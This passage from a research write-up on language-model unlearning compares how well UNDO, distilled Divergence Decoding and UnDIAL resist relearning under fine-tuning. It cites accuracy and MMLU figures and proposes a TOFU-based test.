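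The results on a more realistic model are less impressive. With Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, UNDO made relearning slower but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

### Distilled logit subtraction

Distillation can also turn logit subtraction into a weight change, as in Divergence Decoding. But Merchant and Levy tested the distilled model only by repeated sampling, not by fine-tuning. Their student also starts from the original model, as did the student that quickly relearned Korean.

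The closest available relearning test for distilled Divergence Decoding is of UnDIAL, which trains a model to match its own outputs after their logits are adjusted. Both methods start from the old weights, but UnDIAL doesn't subtract an anti-expert. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, UnDIAL lowered accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 46.5 percent, and relearning raised it to 79.5 percent. A stronger version lowered accuracy to 7.9 percent, and relearning raised it to 61.3 percent. Distilled Divergence Decoding is unlikely to do much better, but the methods differ enough that only a test could settle it.

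A version with a better chance of withstanding further fine-tuning would train a new student network to imitate the three combined models on general text as well as the texts to forget. For an 8-billion-parameter student and two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, each training token would take about 40 percent more compute than in ordinary training. Testing the existing version would take much less compute. Merchant and Levy's TOFU experiments already include a retrained model, so the test would only require fine-tuning that model and the existing version on some of the forgotten authors and comparing how quickly they learn about the others.
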